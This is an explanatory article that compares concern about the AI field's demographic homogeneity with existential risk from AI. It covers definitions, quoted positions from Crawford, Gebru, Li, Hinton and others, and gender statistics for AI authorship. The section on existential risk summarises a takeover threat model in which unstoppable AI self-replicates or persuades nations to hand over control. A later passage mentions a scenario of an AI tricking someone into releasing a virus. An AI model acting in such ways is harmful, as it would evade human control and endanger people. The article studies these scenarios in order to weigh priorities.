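# Lack of diversity in AI research and existential risk from AI: how the two priorities are argued and compared

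## What is being compared

Since the mid-2010s, some researchers and commentators have ranked the lack of diversity in AI research against existential risk from AI. The worry about diversity is that most people who design and study AI systems come from a few groups, by gender, race, class or country. The worry about existential risk is that AI could kill everyone, or leave humanity alive but permanently unable to shape its own future. Some think the make-up of the field is the more pressing problem. Others answer that no harm AI does today comes near extinction in scale. A third view is that the field's lack of diversity is a reason to expect a catastrophe, so anyone who fears one should care about diversity too.

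These positions are hard to compare because "diversity", "existential" and "priority" each have several meanings, and people on all sides switch between them.

### Lack of diversity

Demographic homogeneity, or lack of diversity, is the over-representation of a few groups among the people who do a kind of work. It can be measured from personnel records, without asking people for their opinions. Viewpoint diversity is variation in beliefs, methods and values. A group can have plenty of one kind of diversity and little of the other. Ten men and women from ten countries may agree on nearly everything about AI if they all wrote their doctorates under the same supervisor, while four Englishmen trained in law, anthropology, statistics and theology may agree on very little. Inclusion is whether people from under-represented groups have a say in decisions after they are hired.

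Published definitions of diversity and inclusion cover more than the workforce. *Diversity and Inclusion in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines diversity as the representation of differences in people's attributes, and inclusion as proactively involving the relevant people, including those AI affects. It applies both to five "pillars" (humans, data, process, system and governance). A company could therefore hire representatively and still train its systems on data that cover half the world badly. *AI for All* (2023) uses the same scheme but also describes a rival usage, in which diversity concerns differences in social and political power, and inclusion concerns how well the options a system offers match an individual user. Someone who complains about inclusion in that sense may be thinking of image search results and have no view on who works at the search company.

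Cognitive diversity and demographic diversity are easy to conflate. *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites growing evidence that cognitive diversity improves decisions, and concludes that development teams should include social scientists and philosophers and should also mix genders, ethnicities and cultures. The conclusion about philosophers follows well enough, but the one about gender and ethnicity also assumes that people who differ in those ways think differently about the decisions in question. That may often be true, but *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that group diversity does not guarantee epistemic diversity. That paper is about the text that language models produce, so it supplies the distinction but no evidence about research teams.

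### Existential risk from AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk*, defines an existential risk as one that could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or permanently and drastically ruin its chances of a good future. His earlier essay *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A recession in one country is local and "endurable", genocide is local and "terminal", a thinning ozone layer is global and endurable, and an existential risk is global and terminal. Catastrophic risk is a looser term that covers very large loss of life or control, whether or not humanity could recover.

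Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) note in the glossary of *Views on AI aren't binary* that people who study the social harms of AI often use "existential" for threats to the existence of particular individuals or communities. The grid helps with this ambiguity, because in Bostrom's terms those threats are terminal but personal or local. Two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether AI already poses existential risks because they use the word differently.

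Even the global sense is not precisely defined. The philosopher Hilary Greaves finds it not completely clear what the notion amounts to. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), she asks, among other things, whether to define it by a loss of expected value (the size of each outcome multiplied by its probability) or by a loss of potential. If AI propped up a worldwide dictatorship that had a one-in-a-million chance of ever falling, the future would lose nearly all its expected value but keep some of its potential. Extinction doesn't raise this problem, which is one reason arguments about AI so often use it as the example.

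Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe how AI could cause human extinction. Developers build, and somebody deploys, a technology that changes the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, farming and industry included. No group of people can stop or reverse the change, even if they all want to. Critch and Krueger call such a technology prepotent and describe three abilities that might make it so: doing science and engineering better than the world's top experts combined, copying itself and using up resources faster than people can respond, or persuading nations to hand over control. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines already operate under the ocean and on Mars. If the changes keep accumulating and nobody has made sure that they stay within what people can survive,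 one of them eventually exceeds those limits and people die as a side effect, much as a virus kills its host without being cleverer than the host. This process requires neither malice on the machine's part nor superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

Critch and Krueger's account is conditional at every step. They do not argue that extinction is likely, and they leave open how much care would keep a prepotent technology survivable. They judged the AI systems of 2020 too limited to pose a risk on this scale. They list the human errors that could lead to extinction: rival teams could fail to coordinate, developers could fail to notice that a system has become unstoppable or that its workings are incompatible with human survival, or somebody could release a system while knowing the danger. Particular people in particular organisations make these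 errors, so the choice of people could conceivably matter.

### Present harms and the two research communities

Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, surveillance and poor working conditions. Critch and Krueger point out that problems of fairness and accountability could eventually threaten human survival if the systems involved gain much more influence over the world.

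People who study AI's present harms are usually grouped under "AI ethics", and those who study catastrophic risk under "AI safety". *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses these names "for the sake of convenience" and adds that AI alignment, which considers how to fit AI to human values, is sometimes treated as a third camp. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the safety community to Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the ethics community to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. They found that 83.1% of co-authorship links among authors with at least two papers joined people from the same community. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score about 3,500 papers from both fields and classed 95.4% as disengaged from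 the tensions between the two. Bristow and colleagues, among others, consider the two-camp picture a caricature.

### Four claims

Someone who sets diversity against extinction may be making any of four claims:

- (A) The homogeneity of the AI field is a more pressing problem than existential risk from AI.
- (B) The present harms of AI are a more pressing problem than existential risk from AI.
- (C) The fear of extinction by AI is itself a product of the field's homogeneity.
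- (D) The field's homogeneity makes an AI catastrophe more likely.

People often make claim B without claim A. The AI researcher Sara Hooker, interviewed in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* in September 2026, worries about misinformation and unequal access, not extinction. She made no argument there about the gender or race of AI researchers. Timnit Gebru, known for her research on racial and social bias in AI, comes close to making claim B in Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, where she complains that talk of hypothetical future machines leaves existing discrimination in the background.

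Getting from B to A requires the added premise that homogeneity causes much of the present harm and that a different workforce would cause less. Many people in the industry believe this. *The role of team diversity in AI systems development* (2026) reports that software practitioners saw a diverse team as a safeguard against bias because it provides several checks during development. Their belief doesn't establish that diverse teams cause less harm. Even if they do, A may not follow, because homogeneity may account for too little of the harm. Suppose present harms amount to 100 units of expected loss and existential risk to 60, and homogeneity accounts for 30 of the 100, with weak laws, careless customers and the profit motive behind the rest. Homogeneity then ranks below existential risk, even though present harms as a whole rank above it.

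A can also be true when B is false. If employers shut women out of a well-paid and powerful profession, they wrong the women who would have worked in it, regardless of how the products affect anyone else. Someone who gave enough weight to that wrong, and little to the danger of extinction, could accept A while believing that the products did hardly any harm.

C is a different sort of claim because it explains why people hold a belief and does not by itself rank the priorities. The charge, roughly as Bristow and colleagues report it, is that researchers on catastrophic risk present their priorities as impartial, but are mostly highly educated white men from affluent, secular backgrounds, and this shapes what they find urgent. Anyone who accepts the charge has a reason to trust those researchers' judgement less, but would need another argument to conclude that the risk is low, since a belief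 can have a poor origin and still be true.

D is the view that existential risk from AI is serious and that homogeneity is one of its causes. Critch and Krueger come close to this view when they argue that collaboration among diverse stakeholders in overseeing AI could weaken the incentive to race and restrain idiosyncratic risk-taking. The stakeholders they have in mind are people and institutions that differ ideologically, politically and ethically, so their argument bears more on viewpoint diversity and inclusion than on the demographic makeup of a laboratory's staff.

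A and D are compatible, even though A demotes existential risk and D appeals to it. If R is the expected loss from existential risk, s is the share of R that would disappear if the field were diverse, and H is all the other harm that homogeneity does, then the total harm from homogeneity is H + sR. Homogeneity is the larger problem whenever H + sR > R, or H > (1 − s)R. H has to exceed all of R if D is false, since s is then zero, but only half of R if diversity would halve the risk. So D makes A easier to hold, though not by much if s is a percent or two. D also adds little support for someone who holds A because they find extinction incredible, since they think R is tiny and sR is even smaller.

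### Two invented laboratories

Suppose a laboratory's staff mirrored the world's population by gender, race, class and country, and its only purpose was to build superintelligence before its rivals. Taken literally, A would give its supporters no reason to object to this laboratory. They could still object to the concentration of power or the race to build superintelligence, but those objections wouldn't be about the make-up of the workforce. Every link in Critch and Krueger's causal account would remain in place. A supporter of D would expect the laboratory to be safer than an identical one with a homogeneous staff, but how much safer would depend on factors that a headcount doesn't measure, such as what the staff believe and whether they influence decisions. The laboratory may have recruited, from every country, only people who already believed that superintelligence must come soon. Or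 the staff may argue about that daily while three founders decide what to release. If these employees feared extinction as much as anyone does, C would be somewhat weaker, because the fear would have appeared in a diverse staff.

Suppose a laboratory employs only men and sells software for screening job applicants. Independent auditors test the software for unequal treatment of women and ethnic minorities, and it passes every time. A supporter of B would have no objection to the laboratory on the harms the auditors measure. The premise that homogeneous teams make biased products fails in this case, though one case cannot refute a tendency. A supporter of A could reply that auditors test only for problems somebody thought of, so the software may treat deaf applicants badly if nobody involved thought of them. A wider audit could settle that, but it could not settle the complaint that women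 are missing from jobs that bring money and influence. If that complaint is the reason for A, then A is about fairness in employment, and evidence about biased products is irrelevant to it. D does not apply to this laboratory, because software that ranks job applications has no obvious way of leading to catastrophe, whoever writes it.

### Senses of "priority"

"More pressing" has several meanings. One is moral importance, or how much is at stake. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, calculates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% is worth over eight million lives in expectation. He multiplies roughly 8.2 billion living people by 0.001, so the cut must be a tenth of a percentage point, such as from 10% to 9.9%. Cutting a 10% risk by a thousandth of itself would be worth only about 820,000 lives. Neither figure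 includes future generations, so longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority, would call both far too low.

The best use of the next dollar depends not only on how bad a problem is but also on tractability, meaning how far extra effort would reduce the problem, and neglectedness, meaning how little effort it receives now. People who agree entirely about the stakes can therefore disagree about where the dollar should go. Even if extinction were a thousand times worse than discrimination, a dollar spent on preventing it could do less good if nobody knew how to use the money to lower the probability. A scholarship for a student whom the field would otherwise lose has a more predictable result.

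Public attention is a third thing the two priorities compete for. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the divide between ethics and safety as a struggle over scarce resources, and they list attention and public awareness beside funding. The distraction argument, as Roytburg and Miller state it, is that a focus on improbable but enormous risks diverts talent, money and attention from harms that people already suffer. This argument could be sound even if extinction were the graver problem, because extinction might already get more coverage than is useful.

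The comparison can also concern one person's choice of work. In the summer of 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had just received a Fields Medal, announced that he would give up mathematical research for AI safety. According to Gowers, he was very worried about extinction and saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. Tsimerman admits that an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more, especially in the short term, than any theory mathematicians could supply. He chose to work on theory anyway because he thinks the problem needs everyone's help and mathematics is what he can offer. A sociologist who understands hiring committees but not machine learning could fully share his view of the danger and still do more good by studying hiring.

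## Who has ranked the two concerns, and in what words

Few of the people best known for comparing the two concerns have said outright that the AI field's lack of diversity is a bigger problem than the risk of extinction. Most of their statements support the claim that AI's present harms are the bigger problem, and some of the speakers don't mention who works in the field. A few add that the fear of extinction comes from the narrow background of the people who feel it. They rarely argue that a lack of diversity makes a catastrophe more likely.

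### 2016

In June 2016 Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who studies the social effects of AI, wrote *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem* for The New York Times. She began with Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom, whose warnings about machines overtaking people had brought in millions of dollars and led to many conferences. Crawford called this "hand-wringing" a distraction from the discrimination already present in algorithms. Her examples included Google's photo app, which had labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, and Nikon's camera software, which had misread Asian faces as blinking. The most serious was software that American judges consult about a defendant's risk of reoffending. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, had found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely future criminals twice as often as white ones.

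All of this supports claim B. The headline suggests A, but editors usually write headlines, and Crawford blamed the photo errors mainly on data, because a system that learns from mostly white faces will do worse on others. Engineers often choose those pictures, so the workforce plays some part in the errors. She offered no such link between the court software, her most serious case of harm, and the people who wrote it. Its maker kept the formula secret, and she wrote that the reason for the skewed predictions was still unknown.

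Crawford did discuss the workforce elsewhere in the article, writing in a passage that Moguldom reproduces that AI will reflect its creators' values, and that inclusivity therefore matters "from who designs it to who sits on the company boards". An argument from B to A needs a premise like this one, but Crawford did not rank the make-up of boards and design teams above extinction. She closed with a version of C, in which the biggest threat to affluent white men is perhaps an artificial "apex predator". The weblog Boing Boing quoted that sentence in full but introduced it without the "perhaps", asking why "rich white guys" act as though the big risk were something like Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

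In Metz's (2021) account, *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?*, Margaret Mitchell criticized the shortage of women in AI without addressing existential risk, and so did not rank the two concerns. Mitchell, then at Microsoft, told Bloomberg News in 2016 that AI had a "sea of dudes" problem. She estimated that she had worked with hundreds of men and about ten women over five years.

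In October 2016 Crawford and Ryan Calo, a law professor, argued for claim B at more length in a comment for *Nature*. They had helped to organise four White House workshops on AI earlier that year. Hospitals and courts were already using AI, they wrote, but there were no agreed methods for assessing its lasting effects on the people subject to it. They described three usual responses to worries about AI's social effects. Companies follow the rules and fix whatever the public complains about, designers try to build users' values into a product, and theorists run thought experiments. Crawford and Calo listed the takeover of the world by a superintelligent machine among the thought experiments, alongside the trolley problem. They called all three responses valuable but none of them sufficient. The line above their article makes a stronger claim, that fears about the future are "distracting researchers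 from the real risks".

Crawford and Calo ask for a diversity of disciplines, including philosophy, law, sociology and anthropology, and don't discuss the gender or race of AI researchers. One of their cases shows why they wanted other disciplines involved. A 2015 study described a machine-learning system that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most situations but advised doctors to send people with asthma home, although they are at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records from which the system learned who needed further care. Somebody who knew the hospital's rules might have caught the mistake, and that person's gender or race would have made no obvious difference. Crawford and Calo also wanted developers to consult residents about the police data behind Chicago's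 predictions of who would be involved in a shooting. This kind of inclusion gives a say to the people the system affects, but it could leave the staff unchanged.

The statement closest to claim A is a Facebook post by Timnit Gebru, then a doctoral student at Stanford. According to Metz, she wrote it on her first night home from the 2016 meeting of the field's main conference in Barcelona. She said she was not worried about machines taking over the world, but wrote, "I'm worried about groupthink, insularity and arrogance in the A.I. community". She added that the hype around AI and the demand for people to work on it made her more worried. Her reason was that the people who create a technology are a big part of the system, and that if the field actively excludes many people from creating AI, it will benefit a few and harm a great many.

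Retellings of the post differ in ways that affect what it supports. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, quotes both the sentence about exclusion and the one about groupthink. The Guardian's *‘There was all sorts of toxic behaviour’* (2023) quotes only the one about groupthink, so someone who reads only that article could think Gebru was complaining about attitudes, which a field could have whatever its demographic makeup. Gebru had counted six other Black people at the conference. Metz puts attendance at 5,500 and Simonite at 8,500, but either way roughly one in a thousand attendees was Black. The Guardian describes the six as "people of colour", which can't be right if, as Metz writes, East Asian and Indian researchers were in the same hall.

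Gebru's post supports A better than Crawford's article does because she directly contrasts the state of the field with a machine takeover and says how the state of the field does harm. But she mixes groupthink, which is a lack of viewpoint diversity, with the demographic exclusion she had just seen in Barcelona, and either can occur without the other. She also wrote only about what worried her, and the post doesn't make clear why a takeover didn't. It may have seemed impossible or far off to her, or she may have thought other people were already working on it.

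She also had reasons to worry about the lack of diversity that didn't depend on the products. At a Google party during the 2015 conference in Montreal, strangers in Google Research T-shirts surrounded her. One grabbed her for a hug, and another kissed her on the cheek and took a photograph. Simonite reports that she had already started an email list for Black researchers by the time of the post. The list grew into an organisation, Black in AI, which held its first workshop at the same annual conference in December 2017.

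### Fei-Fei Li, 2017 and 2018

Gebru's doctoral adviser, Fei-Fei Li, created ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that helped to start the boom in deep learning. According to Stanford HAI's *Bill Gates joins graduates of Stanford AI4ALL in a fireside chat* (2019), she became concerned around 2014 that a very narrow group of people was developing a technology that could affect everyone. In response, she and a doctoral student, Olga Russakovsky, set up a summer camp to interest girls in AI, and 200 people applied for 24 places. Two years later they turned it into a non-profit organisation, AI4ALL, for young people from under-represented groups.

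Li and the philanthropist Melinda Gates promoted that work in a joint interview with the magazine Backchannel in June 2017. In the extracts in Clark's *Melinda Gates and Fei-Fei Li Want to Liberate AI* (2017), Li says that AI is about to change humanity more than anything before it, and that the field is missing a whole generation of diverse technologists and leaders. Gates argues that without women and people of colour doing the technical work "we will bias systems", and that undoing this in a decade or two would be close to impossible.

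Neither woman mentions extinction in those extracts, so the extracts don't support A or B as rankings. Gates does link the workforce to harm, and A usually depends on that link. Her point about timing is also unusual, because people normally cite permanence to set existential risk apart from other dangers. If she is right that early bias is nearly irreversible, "we can fix it later" is a poor reason for putting diversity second. The damage would still fall well short of an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, since a world with biased software could have most of its future intact.

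Li made the comparison with existential risk the following year, in a magazine profile, *Fei-Fei Li's Quest to Make AI Better for Humanity* (Hempel, 2018). Hempel followed her to a US House science committee hearing, where she was the only woman among the witnesses, who included the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Hempel contrasts Li with the "mostly male tech leaders" who had been warning of an existential threat. According to Hempel, Li thinks people give those fears too much weight and is more concerned with how AI will change work and daily life. This is claim B, though the contrast between the sexes is in Hempel's words, not Li's.

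Li goes further elsewhere in the profile, saying that if we wake up in twenty years and still see a lack of diversity among technology's leaders and practitioners, "that would be my doomsday scenario". She names a lack of diversity where others name extinction, and apart from Gebru's post, this is the most direct support for A in these statements. But the phrase is a figure of speech. Li describes unfair loan decisions and neural networks that work badly on Black faces, and does not weigh these harms against human extinction.

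The profile also contains some of claim C. In Hempel's account, Li reflected that many of AI's creators had been boys with science-fiction dreams, who imagined dangers out of *The Terminator* and *Blade Runner*. She saw nothing wrong with worrying about such things but thought it a narrow view of what could go wrong. She said her own laboratory was still predominantly male.

### Google and "Stochastic Parrots"

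Gebru joined Google in September 2018 to lead a team on the ethics of AI with Mitchell, who had moved there from Microsoft. Some of the companies concerned were by then hostile to the evidence for present harms. When Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji published a study of how badly an Amazon service identified the sex of darker-skinned women, an Amazon executive, Matt Wood, dismissed it. Metz reports that Wood called such tests inconsistent with how the service was supposed to work and the conclusions false and misleading. Wood was disputing part of the evidence for present harms. He didn't claim that extinction matters more or defend the make-up of Amazon's staff.

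In late 2020 Gebru, Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender and others wrote a paper, known as "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. They argued that such models learn from text that over-represents dominant points of view, and that the models can then amplify prejudice. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. By her account, they complained that it was too bleak and ignored how Google had engineered its own systems to avoid the problems. Gebru said that she would leave unless Google met certain conditions, including telling her who had reviewed the paper. Google ended her employment at once and maintains that she resigned, while she says that Google fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021.

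The affair was about inclusion as much as headcount. Simonite writes that the team was more diverse than the rest of the company in gender, race and academic background, and that Gebru believed this helped it notice problems others overlooked. Managers elsewhere in the company could still stop its paper. Meredith Whittaker, who now runs the messaging app Signal, told Simonite that Google had in effect announced that it would not tolerate this sort of critical research. She wasn't ranking the two concerns, but if she was right, hiring people from under-represented groups does little for the public when the company can overrule them on the subjects they were best placed to raise.

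### 2023: two letters and their critics

The Future of Life Institute (2023), a non-profit organisation, published an open letter in March 2023 calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed it within days, including Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its first footnote cites "Stochastic Parrots", followed by Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as if the two supported the same worry.

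Bender objected almost at once on Twitter, writing that the letter seemed to feed the hype about AI while being presented as a warning about its dangers, according to Fortune (2023). On 31 March she, Gebru, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major published a joint reply through DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google. They wrote that the harms of "so-called AI" are real and present and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

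The four supported some of the letter's measures and had proposed them themselves, such as watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their complaint that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals and steered discussion towards imaginary digital minds. They also described the Future of Life Institute as a longtermist organisation. In the passage that Axbom (2023) quotes, they associated it with a future in which enhanced "posthumans" colonise space and create trillions of digital people, and said they were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed the letter.

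This is claim B with a little of C, but the C part is about ideology, since people of any race or gender can believe in longtermism. The summary at the top of the reply also leaves out the make-up of AI research, even though two of the four people who wrote it had been among the field's best-known critics on that subject. Where the summary mentions labour, it objects to exploitation. The workers Gebru and her colleagues have had in mind include content moderators in Kenya, some of whom took home as little as $1.32 an hour for screening out violent and abusive material to train ChatGPT. They work in the AI industry and are mostly not white men, but a more representative research staff in California would not raise their pay.

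In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had worked at Google, began to warn publicly about the technology he had helped create. Jake Tapper of CNN asked him about Gebru's dismissal from Google, on which he had kept quiet at the time. Hinton answered that her ideas "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (Rolling Stone India, 2023) reports this answer and his later explanation that he had kept quiet because he had had no dealings with Gebru at Google and colleagues he trusted disagreed about her case.

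When the magazine asked whether he stood by the comparison, Hinton said that he considered replacement by a much more intelligent machine a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. He added that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". He ranked the threats but left partly open whether the field should recruit differently, because the case for that can also rest on unfairness to the people the field shuts out. He said nothing specifically about who gets to do AI research, and he could consistently support changing recruitment while considering superintelligence the greater danger.

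The magazine replies that the effect of racism and sexism on real people is itself "an existential concern", using "existential" in the narrower sense that Bristow and colleagues recorded. One of the article's cases is Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested because of a false face match when she was eight months pregnant, and held for 11 hours. The arrest was a grave wrong to her, but Hinton was talking about a threat to everyone.

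Later in May The Guardian published an interview in which Gebru called talk of an AI takeover "extremely distracting". She said that talking about what a powerful tool might do treats the tool as the agent and lets the people who build it for profit say that the problem isn't them. The article also mentioned her 2016 post, so the two concerns appear close together. But she said the talk distracted from "real harms", and the remedies she proposed were regulation and a motive other than profit.

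A much shorter text appeared on 30 May, a single sentence that calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Goudarzi (2023) reports that more than 350 people signed it, including Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The sentence is not quite the opposite of claim B, though readers often take it that way. It compares extinction by AI with other threats to whole societies and leaves out discrimination, so someone could sign it and also believe that a homogeneous field is an equally urgent problem. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, which hosts the statement, said at the time that systemic bias and misinformation were also important and urgent risks, and that societies can manage several risks at once. Gebru objected to the people delivering the message,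 some of whom had put billions of dollars into the companies building the systems.

Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's team on the ethics of machine learning, gave the fullest version of claim C from that year. She told Rolling Stone India that it was unsurprising that "Doomers" tend to share a race, a gender and a level of income, because people unaffected by structural inequality will look elsewhere for the world's biggest problems. In the same article, Buolamwini stated B plainly, saying that lives are at stake because of over-reliance on technical systems, not because of a superintelligent one. The article also hints at D once, when the writer quotes the sentence on extinction and then immediately asks how that risk would have changed "if we'd listened to Gebru". It then discusses biased language models, face recognition and low-paid moderators, but never returns to extinction to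 answer the question.

Li gave her view again in November 2023, just after publishing a memoir. Asked about Hinton's fears, she said that she respected them and that people should discuss them, but that other risks were "more pressing and urgent". MIT Technology Review's *AI is at an inflection point, Fei-Fei Li says* lists these as misinformation, disruption of people's jobs, bias and invasions of privacy. This is B again, and the list does not include the lack of diversity, which she had called her doomsday scenario five years earlier. Elsewhere in the interview, Li admits that ImageNet was imperfect and says that it takes diverse voices to point out such flaws. In a passage from the memoir that Wired quotes, she traces the flaws to an internet that presents a mostly white, Western and often male picture of everyday life. Any team that collected its photographs from that internet would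 start with the same picture, though a more diverse team might notice the problem sooner.

Whittaker and Gebru have since said more about power than about which concern ranks higher. According to Black Enterprise, Whittaker argues that people from diverse backgrounds need the power to change things rather than token seats. In the same article, Gebru calls the idea of joining OpenAI's board repulsive and says she would sooner go back to Google, which would not take her back. Changing a board's membership is harder if the people invited refuse to join. In a later interview with Tech Policy Press, Gebru describes present technology as the product of what a few very rich people imagined. Here she criticizes homogeneity of wealth but does not compare it with extinction.

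### September 2026

Warnings of human extinction from AI were front-page news again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic because he thought its work too dangerous. Evan Hubinger, who works there, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called for slower development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him.

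Sara Hooker, who worries about misinformation and unequal access but not extinction, told NDTV that Altman had thought GPT-2, an early language model, too dangerous to release, though it now looks quaint. That one alarm was premature is weak evidence about a different alarm over far more capable systems. She also objected that a few large companies would set the pace of a slowdown and expect everyone else to accept it, which would lead to unequal access. Her question about who gets to build AI contrasts people inside a handful of companies with those outside, whatever their race or gender. This differs from the older concern about diversity in the workforce, so her position remains B.

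Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and formerly a safety engineer at OpenAI, did not rank the two concerns. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News, she asked for claims that someone could prove or disprove, and compared predictions without them to religious arguments. She also questioned a scenario involving nuclear facilities, which she said have no connection to the public internet. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, got in on a USB drive, she said. Her argument about nuclear facilities makes one route to extinction seem less likely, and so supports ranking other problems higher, whether discrimination, unemployment or the climate.

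In the same report, two people who expect a catastrophe replied to such doubts. Thomas Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, could easily imagine a smarter AI tricking someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the details didn't matter, because the system he fears could start with almost nothing and end up with its own weapons. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, called such appeals to an unfathomable intelligence "handwaving" and said that legislation needs a chain of physical evidence. The three disagreed about whether the danger is real, and none of them mentioned who builds AI.

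Herbert Lin, who studies security at Stanford, came closest to claim C. He said that very few AI people know or even worry about nuclear weapons, and he attributed their readiness to expect limitless progress to the experience of programming. In his view, making a machine come to life is seductive, and people who have done something new tend to think there is no limit to what will follow. This explanation would apply to AI researchers regardless of their gender or where they come from. On his account, recruiting more women and more Africans into AI would therefore produce a more varied group of people with the same fear.

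## Who does AI research, and who studies its catastrophic risks

About a quarter of AI researchers are women, by the broadest recent counts. Black and Hispanic people hold few research posts in American computing. The field is more clearly male than white, since at least half of new computer science doctorates in the United States and Canada now go to foreign students. There is much less evidence about the people who study AI's catastrophic risks. It suggests they are concentrated in North America and Europe, but it isn't enough to show whether they are more often white or male than AI researchers in general.

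### Women among AI authors

The widest count comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses figures from the data firm Zeki. Zeki counts people who have produced visible AI work, such as papers, datasets and new models, and found about 523,000 of them across 21 countries in 2025. Women's share ranges from 17.5% in Japan to 32.3% in Saudi Arabia, and is 27.7% in the United States. The average across the 21 countries, weighted by the number of people counted in each, is 26.5%. In almost every country, the share has barely changed since 2010.

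Zeki's data exclude China, which contributes to more AI papers than any other country, so 26.5% isn't a global figure. The chapter also doesn't explain how Zeki determined gender.

Counts from conferences are lower. Among 15,337 papers at three leading conferences on language processing, women were the first authors of 23.2% and the last authors of 21.7%, according to *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* (2026). The first author has usually done most of the work, and the last usually runs the group. At ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, the shares in 2020 were 10.6% and 9.7%. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020) compares these shares with those in computer science in the United States, where women were 23.2% of doctoral students and 22.6% of faculty. ICLR's reviewers accepted 23.5% of papers with a woman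 as first author and 27.1% of those with a man. That gap explains little of the shortage, because equal acceptance rates would have raised women's share of first authors only to about 12%.

Counts of women in AI research differ partly because they measure different things. Zeki counts each person once. A conference tally of first authors counts papers, so a man with four first-author papers appears four times and a woman who is third author on four papers doesn't appear. For example, women are 19.8% of Zeki's Brazilian authors and inventors, but *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) found that they were 13.9% of first authors at Brazil's conference on intelligent systems between 2015 and 2025.

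Women's share at small conferences also varies widely from year to year. At the Brazilian conference, it was 8.2% in 2022 (seven women), 21.8% in 2023 and 10.6% in 2025. The full series has no steady trend, so comparing only two years can mislead.

Until recently many conferences didn't ask authors for their gender, so researchers inferred it from first names. *The State of NLP Literature* (2019) used American birth records to list names that belong to one sex at least 99% of the time, then looked for those names among the first authors of 44,896 papers on language processing. About 60% of the papers had a match. The other 40% are not a random sample of the field, because the method drops most Chinese authors, whose romanised names are a poor guide to gender, and American records cover names from other countries badly.

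When a method guesses authors' genders from their names, wrong guesses distort the share of women less than unrecognised names do. *Gender differences in scientific careers* (2021) compared its guesses with the known genders of 2,351 scientists and found that 2.4% of those it had labelled men were women, and 4.2% of those it had labelled women were men. If a method with these error rates labelled 20% of a conference's authors as women, the true share would be about 21%. With the error rates of an older method, 1.8% for those labelled men and 12.3% for those labelled women, the true share would be 19%. But suppose a method recognises only 60% of names, and women are 29% of the authors it recognises and 15% of the rest. Its estimate would be 29%, when the true share is about 23%.

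Two estimates for language processing differ by nearly that much. *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026) cites 2017 membership figures that put women at 24% of the field's main association, and a 2020 study that put them at 29% of authors. Missing names may explain some of the gap, though members and authors are also different groups. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) avoided the problem with names by asking researchers directly. It found 25% women and 67% men among 327 active researchers, but they were only about 5% of those eligible.

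These differences make it hard to say how much has changed. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) cites then-current estimates that women were 15–20% of the people publishing in AI and machine learning. Most of the gap between that range and Zeki's 26.5% probably comes from counting different people rather than a rise in women's share, since Zeki's own figures are almost flat over the same period.

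### Doctorates and professorships

Recent figures for women's share of American AI doctorates range from 20.4% to 31%, depending on which subjects count as AI. The lowest figure, from Women in Academia Report's *The Large Gender Gap in Doctoral Awards in Specific Disciplines* (2024), covers 2023 doctorates specifically in artificial intelligence. The highest, from the education chapter of Stanford HAI's AI Index, covers 2024 doctorates in a White House list of "AI software" subjects that includes computer programming and applied mathematics. Women earned 24% of that year's doctorates in a parallel list of "AI hardware" subjects such as electrical engineering.

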